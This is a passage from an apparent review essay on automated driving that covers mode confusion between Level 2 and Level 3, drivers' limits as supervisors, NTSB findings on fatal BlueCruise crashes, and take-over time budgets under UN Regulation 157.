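In a road study by Wilson and colleagues (2020), drivers believed the automation was on when they had to drive. They often realised they were in manual because the car did not slow down as they expected, rather than from its display. Drivers also missed accidental deactivations, even though a sound accompanied the change on the display. Kim and colleagues infer that a sound would have made little difference in Gothenburg either. That inference is reasonable for one kind of sound, but the evidence does not establish it for sounds in general.

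Accidental deactivations in Wilson's study happened early in the trials, which suggests that people learn to avoid them. Endsley (2017) provides evidence that confusion can continue after the first drives. According to *Who's in charge?*, she recorded several instances of mode confusion during a six-month trial of a Tesla Model S and linked them to mode changes that the car did not clearly signal. Drivers can learn which pedal ends Level 2, but practice helps much less with changes they cannot notice.

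### Sorting the errors by cause

An error has a cause in the driver's mind and often another in the car's design. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Dutch research organisation TNO, concentrates on the driver's causes. It attributes mode confusion to wrong perception, wrong knowledge and misjudged safety implications, which are much like the causes Bredereke and Lankenau give.

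The Dutch infrastructure ministry was considering whether the approval of new car types should cover the interaction between driver and vehicle, so TNO examined whether an existing safety standard could be used to assess it. The standard, SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), covers dangers from systems that work as designed. TNO chose mode confusion as its test case, which fits the standard because nothing was broken in any of the Gothenburg errors. The project tested an assessment method and was not meant to measure how often drivers are confused.

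Grouping errors by what in the car or the driver's history led to them is more useful for choosing between designs. The Gothenburg errors fall into four such groups, although an error can have more than one cause and the grouping is partly a matter of judgement.

| Cause | Examples from Gothenburg | Would role-based design address it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental switching | Ending Level 2 with the brake or accelerator | Partly |
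| Deliberate testing | Hands hovering beside the wheel in Level 2 | Very little |
| Wrong expectations | Expecting Level 2 to resume after Level 3; trying to start Level 3 anywhere | Partly |
| Similar behaviour across modes | Letting go in Level 2; holding on in Level 3 | Largely |

None of these trials compared a role-based design with a capability-based one, so the last column is an inference from the causes.

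Accidental switching is mainly a fault in the controls. People brake by reflex, and in the Gothenburg car braking also changed the occupant from supervisor back to driver. Role-based design would not prevent this slip, but it would require designers to notice that the pedal changes the occupant's job and to ask what happens if she misses the change. Missing it does less harm if she was already steering when the automation went off, which is one argument for sharing control.

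In the Gothenburg car, the driver's role could also change without this counting as a change of mode. When the car could not detect the lane markings, Level 2 stopped helping with the steering but kept controlling the speed. The driver then had to do all the steering, although the function she had switched on was still running. Engineers who start from capability have a good reason to design the system this way, because the speed control still works. A designer who starts from the driver's role would probably make speed control alone a separate mode or switch off both functions together.

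Deliberate testing differs from losing track of the mode because the driver may know which mode the car is in. Kim and colleagues cite earlier studies in which drivers learned about automation mainly by trial and error. A driver who lifts her hands a few centimetres from the wheel is running a simple experiment. Novakazi and colleagues therefore did not count deliberate exploration as error in *Mind Over Matter*. No choice of roles will stop people from experimenting, but a car that showed why Level 3 had not started would at least let them learn from the attempt.

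Wrong expectations are the main concern of *Mind Over Matter*. Novakazi and colleagues found 64 errors in the Gothenburg drives and used the drivers' commentary and interviews to assign each one to a single source:

- 28 to a misunderstanding of what the system was for
- 13 to experience with other systems
- 12 to anticipation, such as ideas from the media about what automated cars can do
- 11 to trust in the system in situations that it could not handle

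Before setting off, the researchers told every driver that Level 3 worked only on highways and that the car would offer it. One driver still wanted to use it in the city, saying they had "read about it". The system was a prototype that Volvo's developers had built for the study, so the driver could not have read about it. Drivers whose own cars have adaptive cruise control can switch it on almost anywhere, and may expect the same of Level 3.

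Novakazi and colleagues designed display B to be clearer than display A, but they counted 31 errors with A and 33 with B. They conclude that preconceptions influence drivers more than the display does. The results show that this redesign was not enough, but not that preconceptions caused the errors, because the trial had no group of drivers with different preconceptions to compare. The two researchers who coded the interviews agreed closely, but they could both have been wrong about the cause. The explanation is also nearly circular for mode confusion, because Novakazi and colleagues attribute 24 of the 25 cases to a misunderstanding of the system's purpose, by which they mainly mean a failure to distinguish Level 2 from Level 3.

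Besides the San Francisco and Gothenburg trials, Novakazi's synthesis covers an online survey of about 2,000 drivers in Germany, Spain, the United States and China, and seven months of data from 132 vehicles in Gothenburg, with 12 follow-up interviews. The survey and the vehicle data concerned Level 1 and 2 systems. Survey respondents often used these systems outside the conditions they were designed for, so the errors are not limited to beginners in a prototype.

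Novakazi uses the four studies to derive six factors that shape how a driver perceives automation. Four of them, preconceptions, previous experience, perceived safety and trust, are brought along or built up by the driver. The other two, the vehicle's behaviour and its signals, are what the driver senses on the road. The resulting model is descriptive, and Novakazi did not test whether it predicts errors. Two of the four studies are the trials already described, so the model adds little new evidence about cars with several automated modes.

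Role-based design can address expectations about the car's own rules. If every take-over leads to the same role, a driver has one rule to learn, whichever mode she was in before. Drivers' preferences only partly settle which role that should be. A single manufacturer can do much less about expectations that come from newspaper reports or from habits formed in another brand's car. Novakazi and colleagues recommend better public information, education and standardisation for these, which would help under either design approach.

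Role-based design can help most when drivers lose track of the mode because the car behaves similarly in each one. In the Gothenburg study, Level 2 and Level 3 both kept the car's lane, speed and distance, and differed mainly in what the driver had to do. One driver described the two as "pretty much the same conditions". Drivers can misread even a change of speed. In an example from van der Ploeg and colleagues, a car slows because it is going uphill, and the driver believes that adaptive cruise control is braking for the traffic ahead.

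A larger image on the display may help somewhat. Display A showed a hand on the wheel prominently, while display B showed it only as a small icon. Drivers let go of the wheel in Level 2 four times with A and seven times with B. That difference is too small to prove anything, and the two roles still feel alike with a larger image. A role-based designer can also ask whether both roles belong in one car.

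In *Levels of what?*, Novakazi and colleagues describe how designers can work back from the driver's responsibility to the functions and roads that suit it. The San Francisco car made the difference between roles perceptible. Its steering wheel locked in Level 4, so a person who tried to steer would have felt at once that driving was not her job, and the drivers there mostly knew when they had to pay attention. Engineers who start from capability have little reason to add such a difference, because the same lane-keeping and speed control can serve both modes.

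## Whether people can perform the supervisor's role

A driver who knows that Level 2 is on and that she has to watch the road can still supervise badly. Ronald McLeod, a professor who studies the psychology of engineering design, bought a car with automated functions and drove it alone into Glasgow's rush hour with no training, according to the Hungarian news site Origo. He had taken on what psychologists call a vigilance task, which requires paying attention for a long time with almost nothing to do. McLeod says people can keep this up by willpower only for fairly short periods.

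### Attention over a long drive

Simulator evidence partly supports him. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Greenlee and colleagues in which participants pressed a button whenever they detected a hazard during a 40-minute period. Overall, they did about as well in Level 2 as in manual driving, but their performance fell more steeply in Level 2. As time passed in Level 2, they raised more false alarms and got worse at telling hazardous events from harmless ones, a decline that a ten-minute test might have missed.

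*From Driver to Supervisor* (Figalová, Bieg and colleagues, 2023) compared manual, Level 2 and Level 3 driving on a Bosch test track near Stuttgart. The 30 participants had never used an automated car. Each drove for about 17 minutes in each condition, and the order varied. In Level 2 and Level 3, the car followed the same route at the same speed. The main difference between these two conditions was the person's job, which a video explained before each drive.

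Participants found supervising a Level 2 system about as mentally demanding as driving manually. On a standard workload questionnaire, they rated mental demand at an average of 6.8 in manual driving and 7.4 in Level 2, which is not a significant difference, and at 3.8 in Level 3. The instruction to supervise therefore probably accounts for most of the gap between Level 2 and Level 3, though a fault the researchers staged in Level 2 may have added to it.

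The researchers also recorded brain activity with EEG (electroencephalography). Participants wore headphones that played beeps and, occasionally, an unexpected sound such as laughter or a helicopter. The brain responds to such a sound with a small voltage peak, the P3a, about 300 milliseconds later. The peak averaged 1.44 microvolts in manual driving, 1.05 in Level 2 and 0.92 in Level 3.

Figalová and colleagues had expected the P3a not to drop in Level 2 and to rise in Level 3. Earlier researchers usually took a small P3a to mean that the main task was using up a person's attention, but that explanation hardly fits Level 3, which participants found the easiest. Figalová and colleagues suggest that people who are not driving may pay less attention to their surroundings because sounds from outside matter less to them. They leave the question open, and the difference between manual driving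 and Level 2 was only just significant (*p* = 0.045). The sounds were also unrelated to the road, so the result is weak evidence of how well people watched it.

The staged fault is easier to interpret. About seven minutes into the Level 2 drive, a safety driver in the passenger seat made the car drift slowly to the right. Six of the 30 participants did not detect it (20 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 8 to 39 per cent). The drift was harmless, and some people may have relied on the safety driver. But the participants had no other task, and they had just watched a video with instructions to supervise.

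Results from studies on real roads differ on how demanding supervision is. Figalová and colleagues cite Biondi and colleagues (2018), whose heart-rate data showed a lower load in Level 2 than in manual driving, and McDonnell and colleagues (2021), who found no change in brain activity. Stapel and colleagues (2019) suggest that drivers underestimate how much work passive supervision takes.

### Trust after a thousand good stops

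Attention also depends on whether the driver thinks anything will go wrong. Koopman, in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, imagines two cars that are supposed to stop at stop signs. If a car stops at only half of them, its driver stays ready to brake or switches the function off. If it has stopped at 999 in a row, hardly any driver will be ready to brake when it drives through the next one.

The driver has some reason to trust the car, but her experience supports that trust less than she thinks. A run of 999 successful stops rules out only failure rates above about 1 in 330, at 95 per cent confidence. She can't tell whether the car fails once in 500 stops or once in a million, and that difference determines whether she can safely look away.

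Kyle Shanahan, head coach of the San Francisco 49ers, had used Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system, for years before he crashed into oncoming traffic. According to Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer*, he bent down to pick up his phone, wrongly assuming that the system was on. He said that at 20 miles an hour on autopilot, "I honestly have zero worries." This was a mode error, but trust in the system contributed to it, since a driver supervising a Level 2 system should not reach for a phone even when the system is on.

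A more reliable system can still be safer even if its supervisor becomes less alert. The rate of uncorrected mistakes is the rate of mistakes that require the driver to intervene, multiplied by the probability that she fails to do so in time. Suppose a system makes one such mistake every 1,000 miles and its driver misses 5 per cent of them, which leaves one uncorrected mistake every 20,000 miles. If engineers reduce the system's mistakes to one every 10,000 miles but the driver now misses 28 per cent, there is one uncorrected mistake about every 36,000 miles. These figures are invented, but they show how a tenfold improvement in the software can produce less than a twofold improvement in safety.

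### Waiting to see whether the car has noticed

McLeod describes approaching a slow vehicle while his car did not brake. He could see the danger but could not tell whether the car had detected it, and he wondered how long to wait before taking over. Origo reports that McLeod considers this lack of feedback a basic fault of current cars.

A rough calculation shows how little time a supervising driver has to decide whether to intervene. A car travelling at 70 miles an hour towards a stationary one must begin braking about 163 metres away to stop comfortably, at 3 metres per second squared. If it brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, it can begin as late as 70 metres away. The car covers the distance between those two points in three seconds. If the driver needs 1.5 seconds to react, she has only 1.5 seconds to conclude that the car is not going to brake. If she acts before the 163-metre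 point, she is safe but never finds out whether the car would have stopped.

Lee and colleagues found that supervisors act late even when told that the system cannot detect hazards. In a motion simulator at the University of Leeds, 48 drivers each completed two manual drives and two hands-off Level 2 drives of about nine minutes through a town. In most cases, participants looked at a hazard equally early in both modes, but they braked or steered later in Level 2.

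| Hazard | First action in manual driving | First action in Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing from the left | 0.58 s before the hazard developed | 0.39 s after |
| Pedestrian crossing from the right | 0.02 s after | 0.66 s after |
| Oncoming car turning across the road | 1.64 s before | 0.59 s before |

Participants also took fewer precautions in Level 2 than in manual driving. Some pedestrians walked towards the road but stopped at its edge. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when one of these pedestrians approached from the right after dark, a typical driver had about a 42 per cent chance of braking or steering in manual driving and a 5 per cent chance in Level 2.

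Part of this delay may come from the experiment. The researchers required participants to keep the automation on as much as possible, and braking switched it off, so participants had a reason not to brake for a pedestrian who might stop. But drivers on the road have a similar reason, because switching the system off and on again is a nuisance.

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and colleagues, 2018) provides the clearest evidence that drivers can watch the road and still fail to prevent a crash. It reports three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers used automation that was highly reliable but not perfect. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders to supervise had kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) crashed while looking at the object. Explicit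 instructions about the system's limits and the driver's duties did not prevent these crashes.

Victor and colleagues conclude that engagement depends partly on understanding that one has to act, not only on looking at the threat or holding the wheel. The drivers saw the object but apparently expected the car to deal with it. The exact percentage should not be applied to public roads, because people on a test track may assume that the organisers would keep them safe, and hitting a garbage bag is not very dangerous. The result still shows that a camera can detect that a driver's eyes are on the road seconds before she fails to brake.

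### The crash on Interstate 10

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, examined two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system. Its report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), reconstructs what the driver and car were doing in each crash.

At 9.48 pm on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling east in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. The road was straight, dry and lit. The driver was using BlueCruise in hands-free mode and following navigation directions to a charging station. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the same lane, possibly because its driver was drunk. Another motorist told investigators that neither its tail lights nor its hazard lights were working, according to WTOP News' *Systems that allow drivers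 to take their hands off the wheel* (2026).

A Chevrolet ahead of the Ford swerved into the right-hand lane and missed the Honda. The Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 miles an hour. Neither the Ford nor its driver had braked or steered to avoid it. The Honda's driver died, and the Ford's driver had minor injuries.

A camera on the steering column had tracked the Ford driver's eyes. In the last five seconds, he looked at the central screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.0 and the road for 0.2. The car covered about 167 metres in that time, and he was looking ahead for about 33 of them. (An earlier passage in the NTSB's report gives his total time looking ahead as 0.4 seconds, but the itemised glances add up to one second.)

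The monitoring system classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. It was designed to give an alert after five continuous seconds of looking away, and any glance at the road of at least 0.2 seconds restarted the count. His glances at the screen all lasted less than two seconds, so it gave no alert.

The car was also not going to slow down for the Honda. Above 65 miles an hour, the adaptive cruise control that BlueCruise relies on does not respond to stationary vehicles. Ford designed it this way to prevent sudden braking for signs and bridges. Automatic emergency braking was switched on but did not activate, and Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect such a system to respond reliably in these conditions. The driver was therefore responsible for detecting stopped cars on a fast road, a kind of duty that leftover allocation can produce. The owner's manual does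 not mention the 65-mile-an-hour limit.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, which stemmed from overreliance on the automation. The data firmly establish the distraction, but the overreliance is an inference, since drivers also look at navigation screens when they are steering the car themselves. The driver did respond to prompts in a ten-minute recording that ended five and a half minutes before the crash. The car twice prompted him to put his hands on the wheel, and both times he did so within two seconds.

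### Later findings

Eight days later, another Mach-E with hands-free BlueCruise on hit two stationary cars in a Philadelphia work zone, killing two people. It was travelling at 72 miles an hour where the limit was 45. The driver was drunk and probably using her phone. This crash is weaker evidence about ordinary supervision, because a drunk driver is dangerous in any car. But it also showed that the monitoring system could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight.

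Ford responded that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). If nothing was broken, the crashes happened with the system working as designed, so the design needs to change.

Some crashes that drivers attribute to automation have other causes. In June 2026, a Tesla raced down a street in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman in her home. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, but NTSB investigators concluded that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator hard (Condon, 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*). NHTSA opened a separate investigation, more relevant to supervision, after crashes in which Tesla's system did not alert drivers to take control in fog and other poor visibility.

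Nobody can reliably calculate from American crash reports how often supervision fails. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents involving Level 2 systems, about 85 per cent of the national total, while nine manufacturers reported fewer than ten each. The NTSB attributes much of this gap to differences in how manufacturers learn of crashes. Tesla's cars often transmit crash information to the company, whereas Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from an online forum.

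### Monitoring, warnings and lockouts

Defenders of Level 2 can reply that these failures came from poor monitoring and that better monitoring would make supervision workable. A camera can detect inattention within seconds, and the car can then warn the driver, slow down or refuse to continue. If a driver keeps looking away, Ford's system already adds sounds and vibration to its visual warning, then brakes to about 6 miles an hour or a complete stop, but this sequence never started in San Antonio.

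The NTSB wants Ford to make its system count repeated short glances away from the road and recognise a phone in the driver's line of sight. Such a system would probably have warned the San Antonio driver. It would not have helped the 21 drivers who crashed on the test track, because they were already looking at the object. The test-track experiment provides good evidence both that reminders change where people look and that this may not be enough to prevent a crash.

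Keeping hands on the wheel has similar limits. Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, told WTOP News that people who are allowed to take their hands off the wheel will probably take their minds off driving too. Lee and colleagues support her view by citing a study by Hussain and colleagues in which participants reacted faster to silent failures in hands-on Level 2 than in hands-off Level 2. But holding the wheel did not prevent crashes in Victor's experiments.

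Lockouts, which switch the system off when a driver is inattentive, have less evidence behind them. In interviews for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one driver described forgetting to nudge the wheel while listening to music or making a phone call. The car would then beep and, in the driver's words, "kick you out". Such accounts show that lockouts occur but don't establish that people supervise better afterwards. Another driver found it hard to show that their hands were on the wheel without accidentally switching off Tesla's Autopilot, so a check on attention can cause an unintended mode change.

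### Koopman's conditions

Koopman accepts that Level 2 can be safe, but only if manufacturers design it around what supervisors can do. He bases his conditions on earlier research and experience, and does not test them. Several can be compared with the NTSB's findings on BlueCruise.

| Koopman's condition | BlueCruise in the crashes |
|---|---|
| The car monitors the supervisor effectively | A glance of 0.2 seconds restarted the count, and a phone in front of the driver could pass for the road |
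| The car enforces its operational design domain | Hands-free mode worked only on mapped highways, but also in work zones with reduced speed limits |
| An ordinary driver can understand the limits | The manual did not say that cruise control ignored stationary vehicles above 65 mph |
| The design reduces foreseeable misuse | Drivers could switch off emergency braking, and the monitoring camera's software was not designed to detect impairment |

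Koopman also requires that drivers have enough time to perceive a problem and respond whenever they are expected to intervene. If a car swerves or accelerates too quickly for an ordinary driver to correct, he considers that a design defect, not a failure of supervision. He would go beyond monitoring the driver to attention management, in which the car helps her stay attentive and does not let her use the automation if she is inattentive.

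His preference for clear limits has some experimental support. DeGuzman (2019), in *Driver Gaze Behaviour*, trained 16 people to recognise situations in which the automation would predictably fail. They monitored differently before these failures than before unpredictable ones, and they put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner. The sample is small and few car buyers get such training, but the result suggests that a system that never attempts traffic lights may be easier to supervise than one that handles nearly all of them.

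### From a named role to a performable one

Reuters' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds* (2026) reports that 30 per cent of more than 1,000 transport specialists surveyed in July named misunderstanding or misuse of these systems as the leading cause of safety problems in mobility. Two-thirds believed that advertising overstates what the systems can do. The survey, financed by the brake manufacturer Brembo, measures opinion rather than risk. Its category of misunderstanding and misuse also excludes drivers who understand the supervisor's role and try to perform it but fail.

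The missed drifts near Stuttgart suggest that better names and instructions cannot do much for that driver. If role-based design only replaced "partial automation" with "supervised driving" on the display, the San Antonio driver would still have the same job.

A test of whether people can supervise a particular car would need ordinary drivers, a long uneventful drive and then a silent failure they do not expect. Each driver can be surprised only once, so the test needs many drivers. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 5 per cent of drivers would miss the failure, a manufacturer would need 59 drivers in a row to catch it. If the manufacturer cannot show this, its designers have to change the function or the driver's role.

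## Handover step by step

A Level 3 mode drives the commuter through a traffic jam without needing her to supervise. When the jam clears, the car issues a take-over request, and she has seconds to go from reading her messages to driving in traffic that is speeding up.

Engineers long divided tasks between people and machines in settings such as factories, where a worker could start or stop a task and a late handover did no harm. In *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control*, Merat and Louw (2020) contrast this with driving, where the situation keeps changing while the person gets ready to take over.

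### From the system's limit to normal control

A take-over has eight steps, and each can go wrong.

| Step | What can fail |
|---|---|
| The system detects that it is reaching a limit | It misses the limit or detects it too late |
| It issues a take-over request | The signal is weak, or earlier false alarms have taught her to ignore it |
| She stops her other activity | She finishes her sentence first, or has a laptop on her knees |
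| She looks up | She looks at the dashboard instead of the road |
| She grips the wheel and finds the pedals | She has pushed her seat back, or takes the wheel without switching the automation off |
| She works out what is happening around her | She overlooks a vehicle or misjudges its speed |
| She acts | She brakes when she should steer, or steers too sharply |
| She regains normal control | The car weaves, or she expects help that has ended |

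The steps overlap in practice. The driver may take the wheel while she is still glancing at her phone, and she will probably still be working out the traffic after she starts to steer.

The first step matters most, because a system that does not detect its own limit issues no request, so the commuter has no reason to begin the other steps. Merat and Louw describe a 2019 simulator study in which they and their colleagues made the automation fail silently. Each driver completed two drives. In the Level 2 drive, drivers had to monitor the road and read words on electronic signs, which kept their eyes on the road. In the Level 3 drive, they also did a visual search task on a screen near the gear lever.

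After the silent failure in the Level 3 drive, participants took longer to regain control and left their lane significantly more often. Their eyes also moved more erratically, presumably because they were searching both the road and the dashboard, which showed whether the automation was on. The participants had to look up regularly to read the signs, so a driver absorbed in text messages could do worse.

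False alarms can weaken the second step. Avetisyan, Yang and Zhou (2024), in *Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving*, cite earlier research suggesting that both false alarms and missed hazards reduce trust. The two errors probably affect a Level 3 user differently. She may decide that a request can wait after several false alarms, but a missed hazard may lead her to start checking the road, which is sensible but defeats the mode's purpose of freeing her from watching it.

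Designers can help with the third step. UN Regulation No. 157 governs automated lane keeping systems, a kind of Level 3 function for motorways. According to its introduction, which the car-industry information service MarkLines reproduces, the car must suspend any built-in display that the driver is using for other activities as soon as it issues a take-over request. This stops a film on the central screen but doesn't affect the phone in the commuter's hand.

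### Planned and urgent take-overs

In a planned take-over, the system determines well in advance where its operational design domain ends. If its map shows that the permitted stretch of motorway ends in two kilometres, a car travelling at 80 km/h can alert the commuter a minute and a half ahead. She can finish her message, put the phone away, look around and take the wheel before she has to decide anything.

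An urgent take-over starts with something the system did not predict, such as a fallen load or a failing sensor. All eight steps then have to fit into a few seconds, and the commuter may have to brake or swerve as soon as she has the wheel. The end of a traffic jam usually falls between these cases, since a car can detect that traffic is speeding up but can't predict exactly when traffic will exceed the system's speed limit.

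Whether a take-over is planned or urgent depends partly on the design. A car that received notice of road works that morning can plan the take-over, while one with an old map has to request it urgently. Better maps could therefore improve take-overs even if the commuter's reactions stay the same.

### The time budget

The time budget is the time between the take-over request and the point where the system can no longer drive. If the car keeps a constant speed, it is

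*time budget* = *distance to that point* / *speed*

If a driver has 10 seconds to take over, a car at 80 km/h travels about 222 metres in that time. At 120 km/h, it travels 200 metres in only 6 seconds.

If the sensors can reliably identify a blocked lane 200 metres ahead, the car can give the driver 10 seconds' warning only at speeds up to 72 km/h. To raise the speed without shortening the warning, engineers need longer-range sensors or information from beyond the sensors' range.

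The original Regulation 157 took effect on 22 January 2021 and covered motorway speeds up to 60 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. Under its text, the car may begin the minimal risk manoeuvre no earlier than 10 seconds after the start of the take-over request, except after a severe failure, when it may begin at once. Four seconds is the deadline for making an unanswered request more insistent, although *Learning From Drivers*, a paper on Level 3 take-overs, gives four seconds as the regulation's minimum.

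At 60 km/h, a car travels 167 metres in 10 seconds. In June 2022, the United Nations vehicle standards forum adopted an amendment that raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022). At that speed, a car travels 361 metres in 10 seconds. The higher limit makes the function far more useful, but the car must drive itself safely over more than twice the distance while the commuter gets ready to take over.

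A hazard can appear with less than 10 seconds' warning. If a lorry drops a crate 50 metres in front of the car, a commuter reading her messages cannot respond in time. The regulation therefore requires the system to manage all situations, including failures, while it is on. An engineer who relied on the commuter to avoid the crate would be treating a Level 3 user as a supervisor.

### How long people take

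*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) combined the results of 129 studies. The average take-over time was about 2.7 seconds, but averages from individual experiments ranged from less than a second to nearly 20 seconds. People took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already taken over in the same experiment, and when the request included sound or vibration. They took longer when they were holding a device or doing a visual task.

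Experiments usually record when a person first brakes, steers or switches off the automation. These actions don't show that she has finished the sixth step, working out what is happening around her. Many of the experiments also staged emergencies, which make people act quickly whether or not they are ready. The average of 2.7 seconds is therefore weak evidence that 10 seconds is plenty of time.

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured how long drivers took to resume control when asked to do so without an emergency. Twenty-six people drove a simulator at 70 miles an hour. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds when they had no other task, and between about 3 and 21 seconds when they were reading. A car at that speed travels about 800 metres in 26 seconds.

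Participants had no reason to hurry, so the slowest times don't show that anybody needed 26 seconds. They may have checked the mirrors, adjusted their seat or waited for a convenient moment. This is a good reason to give people plenty of time for a planned take-over, since they may prepare more thoroughly at their own pace.

*Learning From Drivers* cites Eriksson and Stanton for a wider range of take-over times, from about 2 to more than 40 seconds. It also cites Gong and colleagues (2023), who found that urgency and complex traffic substantially increase the time needed for a safe take-over. They and Zhang and colleagues, whose participants were quicker in urgent situations, can both be right, because urgent situations make people act sooner but also give them more to understand before they can act well. The gap between when people act and when they are ready would then be widest in an emergency.

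A manufacturer has to design for drivers who respond slowly as well as for average ones. If drivers answer 98 per cent of take-over requests within the time budget, a fleet that issues 100,000 requests a day will still have 2,000 that nobody answers in time. A longer budget reduces this number, but the wide spread of measured response times suggests that no practical budget will reduce it to zero.

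The time budget can also vary with the commuter's state. A car that detects that the commuter is asleep, or holding a tablet in both hands, could issue its request earlier than it would if they were looking out of the window. Liang (2026) discusses this approach in *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*. It is easier to apply to planned take-overs, because in an urgent one the hazard largely determines how much time there is.

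### Hands on the wheel and an unfinished picture

A car can easily detect that the commuter has gripped the wheel, but this shows only that she has completed the fifth step, which people can do almost by reflex. To drive, she also has to see the surrounding vehicles, understand what they are doing and anticipate where they will be in a few seconds. These are the three parts of situation awareness in the psychologist Mica Endsley's standard definition.

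If the commuter looks up and sees a van in the next lane, she has completed the first part. She needs a second or longer look to tell that it is gaining on her, and only then can she predict that it will be beside her when she changes lane. If her hands are already on the wheel, she may start the lane change after the first look.

Researchers at Binghamton University in New York State compared 17 ice hockey players who had a history of concussion or repeated blows to the head with 17 people of about the same age who did not play high-contact sports. The participants spent an hour in a driving simulator that imitated a Level 3 car. Thompson (2026) describes the study, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, in *Self-Driving Cars Might Not Be Safe For Everyone, Study Says*.

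The players succeeded in 81 per cent of take-overs and the comparison group in 93 per cent, according to Binghamton University's *History of head injury could affect your ability to use self-driving vehicles* (2026). Neither percentage matches a whole number of people out of 17, so the rates must count take-overs, several per participant. The players were also slower to take manual control and maintained it successfully for less time.

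After a take-over, the players had more difficulty answering questions about the traffic. Chao Shi, one of the researchers, said that they were less likely to anticipate what would happen in the next few seconds, which is the third part of situation awareness. A sensor in the steering wheel would not have detected this difference, and an ordinary medical check might not have either, because the players did no worse on cognitive tests and did not report more mental stress.

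With groups this small, a few unusually slow people could account for much of the gap, and the Austrian newspaper Kronen Zeitung cautions that the study does not support firm general conclusions. The two groups may also differ in other ways that affect their driving, because researchers cannot assign head injuries at random. The comparison group's result is at least as important for the design of cars, because people with no history of head injury still failed about one take-over in 14. If the commuter had one take-over on each of 230 working days and failed at the same rate, she would fail about 16 times a year. Her real rate would probably be lower, because most of her take-overs would be at the end of a jam, while the simulator presented complex situations such as construction zones and pedestrians.

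Avetisyan and colleagues tried to measure situation awareness without asking the driver. Participants rode in a simulated Level 3 car, played Tetris on a tablet and rated their own awareness from 0 to 3 every 30 seconds, while sensors recorded their heart rate, skin conductance and eye movements. The researchers used data from 44 people to train a program to predict the ratings. Its predictions were off by 0.71 points on average, nearly a quarter of the scale, and correlated with the ratings at 0.78.

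Such a program could perhaps detect that the commuter has been absorbed in a game and needs an early take-over request. It is much less suited to confirming that she is ready to drive, because it averages its measurements over 30 seconds, longer than most take-overs, and was trained on self-ratings, which cannot reflect what a driver has overlooked.

A car can check more than whether the driver is holding the wheel. Under the original Regulation 157, a driver who takes the wheel after a takeover request switches the automation off only if the system also confirms that she is attentive, for example from the direction of her gaze. Grabbing the wheel while looking at her phone is therefore not enough, though looking at the road doesn't prove that she understands the situation either. A car could also direct her gaze to what she needs to see. *Measuring and Predicting Drivers’ Takeover Readiness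 and Supporting Takeover Transitions* (2023), a report from the AAA Foundation, an American road-safety charity, includes a study of a system designed to do this.

### When nobody responds

If the commuter has fallen asleep or fainted, Regulation 157 requires the car to be able to stop on its own. In Avetisyan and colleagues' simulator, the car continued at 35 miles an hour for seven seconds after a takeover request, covering about 110 metres, then sounded an "Emergency Stop" alarm and stopped immediately.

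A real car needs enough clear road both to wait and to brake. Braking from speed *v* at a constant deceleration *a* takes a distance of *v*²/(2*a*). The table uses a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, which is firm but well short of an emergency stop.

| Speed | Distance in 10 seconds | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m |
| 80 km/h | 222 m | 62 m | 284 m |
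| 120 km/h | 333 m | 139 m | 472 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

At 60 km/h, a sensor range of 200 metres is just about enough for the car to give the commuter 10 seconds at full speed and still stop gently. At 120 km/h, a car that detects a blocked lane at 200 metres would have to begin braking after 1.8 seconds to stop gently. It can instead slow down as soon as it issues the takeover request, which gives her more time, or brake harder at the end.

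Stopping can be dangerous. The car that the Ford hit on Interstate 10 in San Antonio was stationary in the centre lane, and a basic minimal risk manoeuvre could leave a Level 3 car in the same position on a motorway. Stopping in lane is less dangerous in a traffic jam, because the vehicles behind are already moving slowly and their drivers expect to stop. On an open motorway at night, moving to the hard shoulder would be much safer, but the car would have to change lanes by itself. The 2022 amendment to Regulation 157, which raised the speed limit, also added provisions on lane changes and minimal risk manoeuvres.

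The opposite problem arises when an impaired driver asks for control. Merat and Louw ask whether a system that is working properly should grant the request. They suggest giving drivers less authority to take over after a long period of automation, because their attention, alertness and awareness of the traffic are all likely to have declined.

Regulation 157 instead lets the driver override the system at any time. That protects her if the system makes a mistake, and a car that kept control because it misjudged her alertness would be frightening as well as dangerous. But it also lets someone who has just woken up take the wheel of a car that was driving well. For a planned take-over, a reasonable compromise would be for the car to keep steering for a few seconds while it checks that she is looking at the road, but during a fault that delay could take up time she needs.

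### Which mode should come next

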